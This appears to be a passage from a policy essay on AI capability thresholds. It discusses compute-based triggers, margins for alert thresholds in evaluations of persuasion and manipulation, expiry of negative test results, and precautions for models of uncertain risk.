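A threshold lowered to $10^{25}$ FLOP would cover GPT-4o but not the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which took about $7\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The Llama model roughly matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o only with help from a reward model built on GPT-4o, so the system depended on a model above that threshold. Still, the extra training would hardly change the total compute a regulator counts.

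The overall slope in the conversation experiments predicts a difference in persuasiveness of only 1.6 points between models trained with $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP, so no compute threshold would separate persuasive models from unpersuasive ones very well. A threshold low enough to cover every persuasive model would also cover many harmless ones.

Compute rules are still useful because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and regulators can check that figure more easily than a claim about ability. A model trained with a lot of compute may also have dangerous skills that nobody has thought to test. The rules are best understood as a way of choosing which models to examine first. The EU's law allows for errors in both directions by letting regulators designate a model below the threshold and letting a developer argue that a model above it doesn't pose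 the risks the law targets.

For skills with flat curves, regulators need an additional trigger. They could use test results, but testing every small model would be expensive. For manipulation, a product's number of users may be a better guide, since a moderately persuasive chatbot with 100 million users can influence far more people than a slightly better one with 10,000. A rule based on user numbers would miss small, targeted campaigns, so it could only supplement other triggers.

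### Making a negative result good enough

Developers could fairly object that no negative result could meet all these demands, since there is always another method to try. If so, the threshold would serve no purpose, and developers might as well apply safeguards to everything or stop testing.

The objection would be right if a claim of inability had to be certain and permanent. It doesn't. A developer can decide before testing how low a score has to be, how much effort the testers will make and how long the result will count. Suppose a model is over a threshold at a score of 60. The developer could work out an alert threshold by adding up the ways in which the measured score might understate the risk before the next test:

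| Reason for the margin | Points |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | 4 |
| Better elicitation by users after release | 8 |
| Ten times more training compute in the next model | 2 |
| Changes in post-training | 4 |
| Total | 18 |

The alert threshold would then be 42. A model that scored 40 would pass, and the developer could release it without the extra safeguards, even though a critic could still imagine a better test. A model that scored 45 would need closer assessment. Adding the four figures is cautious, because they are unlikely to all reach their limits at once, but a developer that wants a smaller margin can justify one with better data.

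If ability rose by 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the total margin would be 22 points and the alert threshold would be 38, so the model that scored 40 would no longer pass. Good evidence that ability rises slowly can therefore change a decision, but it affects only the third row of the table, and the allowance for better elicitation is four times as large.

The developer has to set the margin before it sees the scores. Google allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. This can be legitimate, because the original threshold may prove too cautious. But passing would mean very little if a company could move the threshold whenever it became inconvenient. A change would be more credible if the company justified it in writing with evidence other than the new model's score,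 and an outside evaluator checked the justification.

The result also needs an expiry date. Google's flat result for situational awareness was out of date after about three months, so a year without review would be hard to defend for a skill that is changing quickly. Six months might be reasonable for a skill that has stayed level through several model generations under good testing. An expiry date also limits how long an undetected mistake can affect decisions.

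The claim should end early if the model gets another round of post-training, memory, better tools or a much larger token budget. It should also end early if the price of running the model falls sharply, because an attacker could then afford more attempts. The same applies if someone publishes a method that draws out more of the skill from similar models, or if there is evidence that people are already using the model to cause the harm. Publishing the weights is also a trigger, but after that the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. A claim that may expire in six months is a poor basis for an irreversible decision, so the margin for an open release should cover several years of improvement in other people's methods.

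Some models will still fall between the alert threshold and the capability threshold, where testers can show neither that they are safe nor that they are dangerous. Developers could treat these models as possibly over the capability threshold and still release them with precautions. For manipulation, the precautions could be monitoring for coordinated campaigns, limiting how many conversations one account can run, and testing each update on people before releasing it widely. These measures are less burdensome than a ban, and the monitoring data would show whether people were using the model to manipulate others at scale, which an experiment with 610 volunteers can't.
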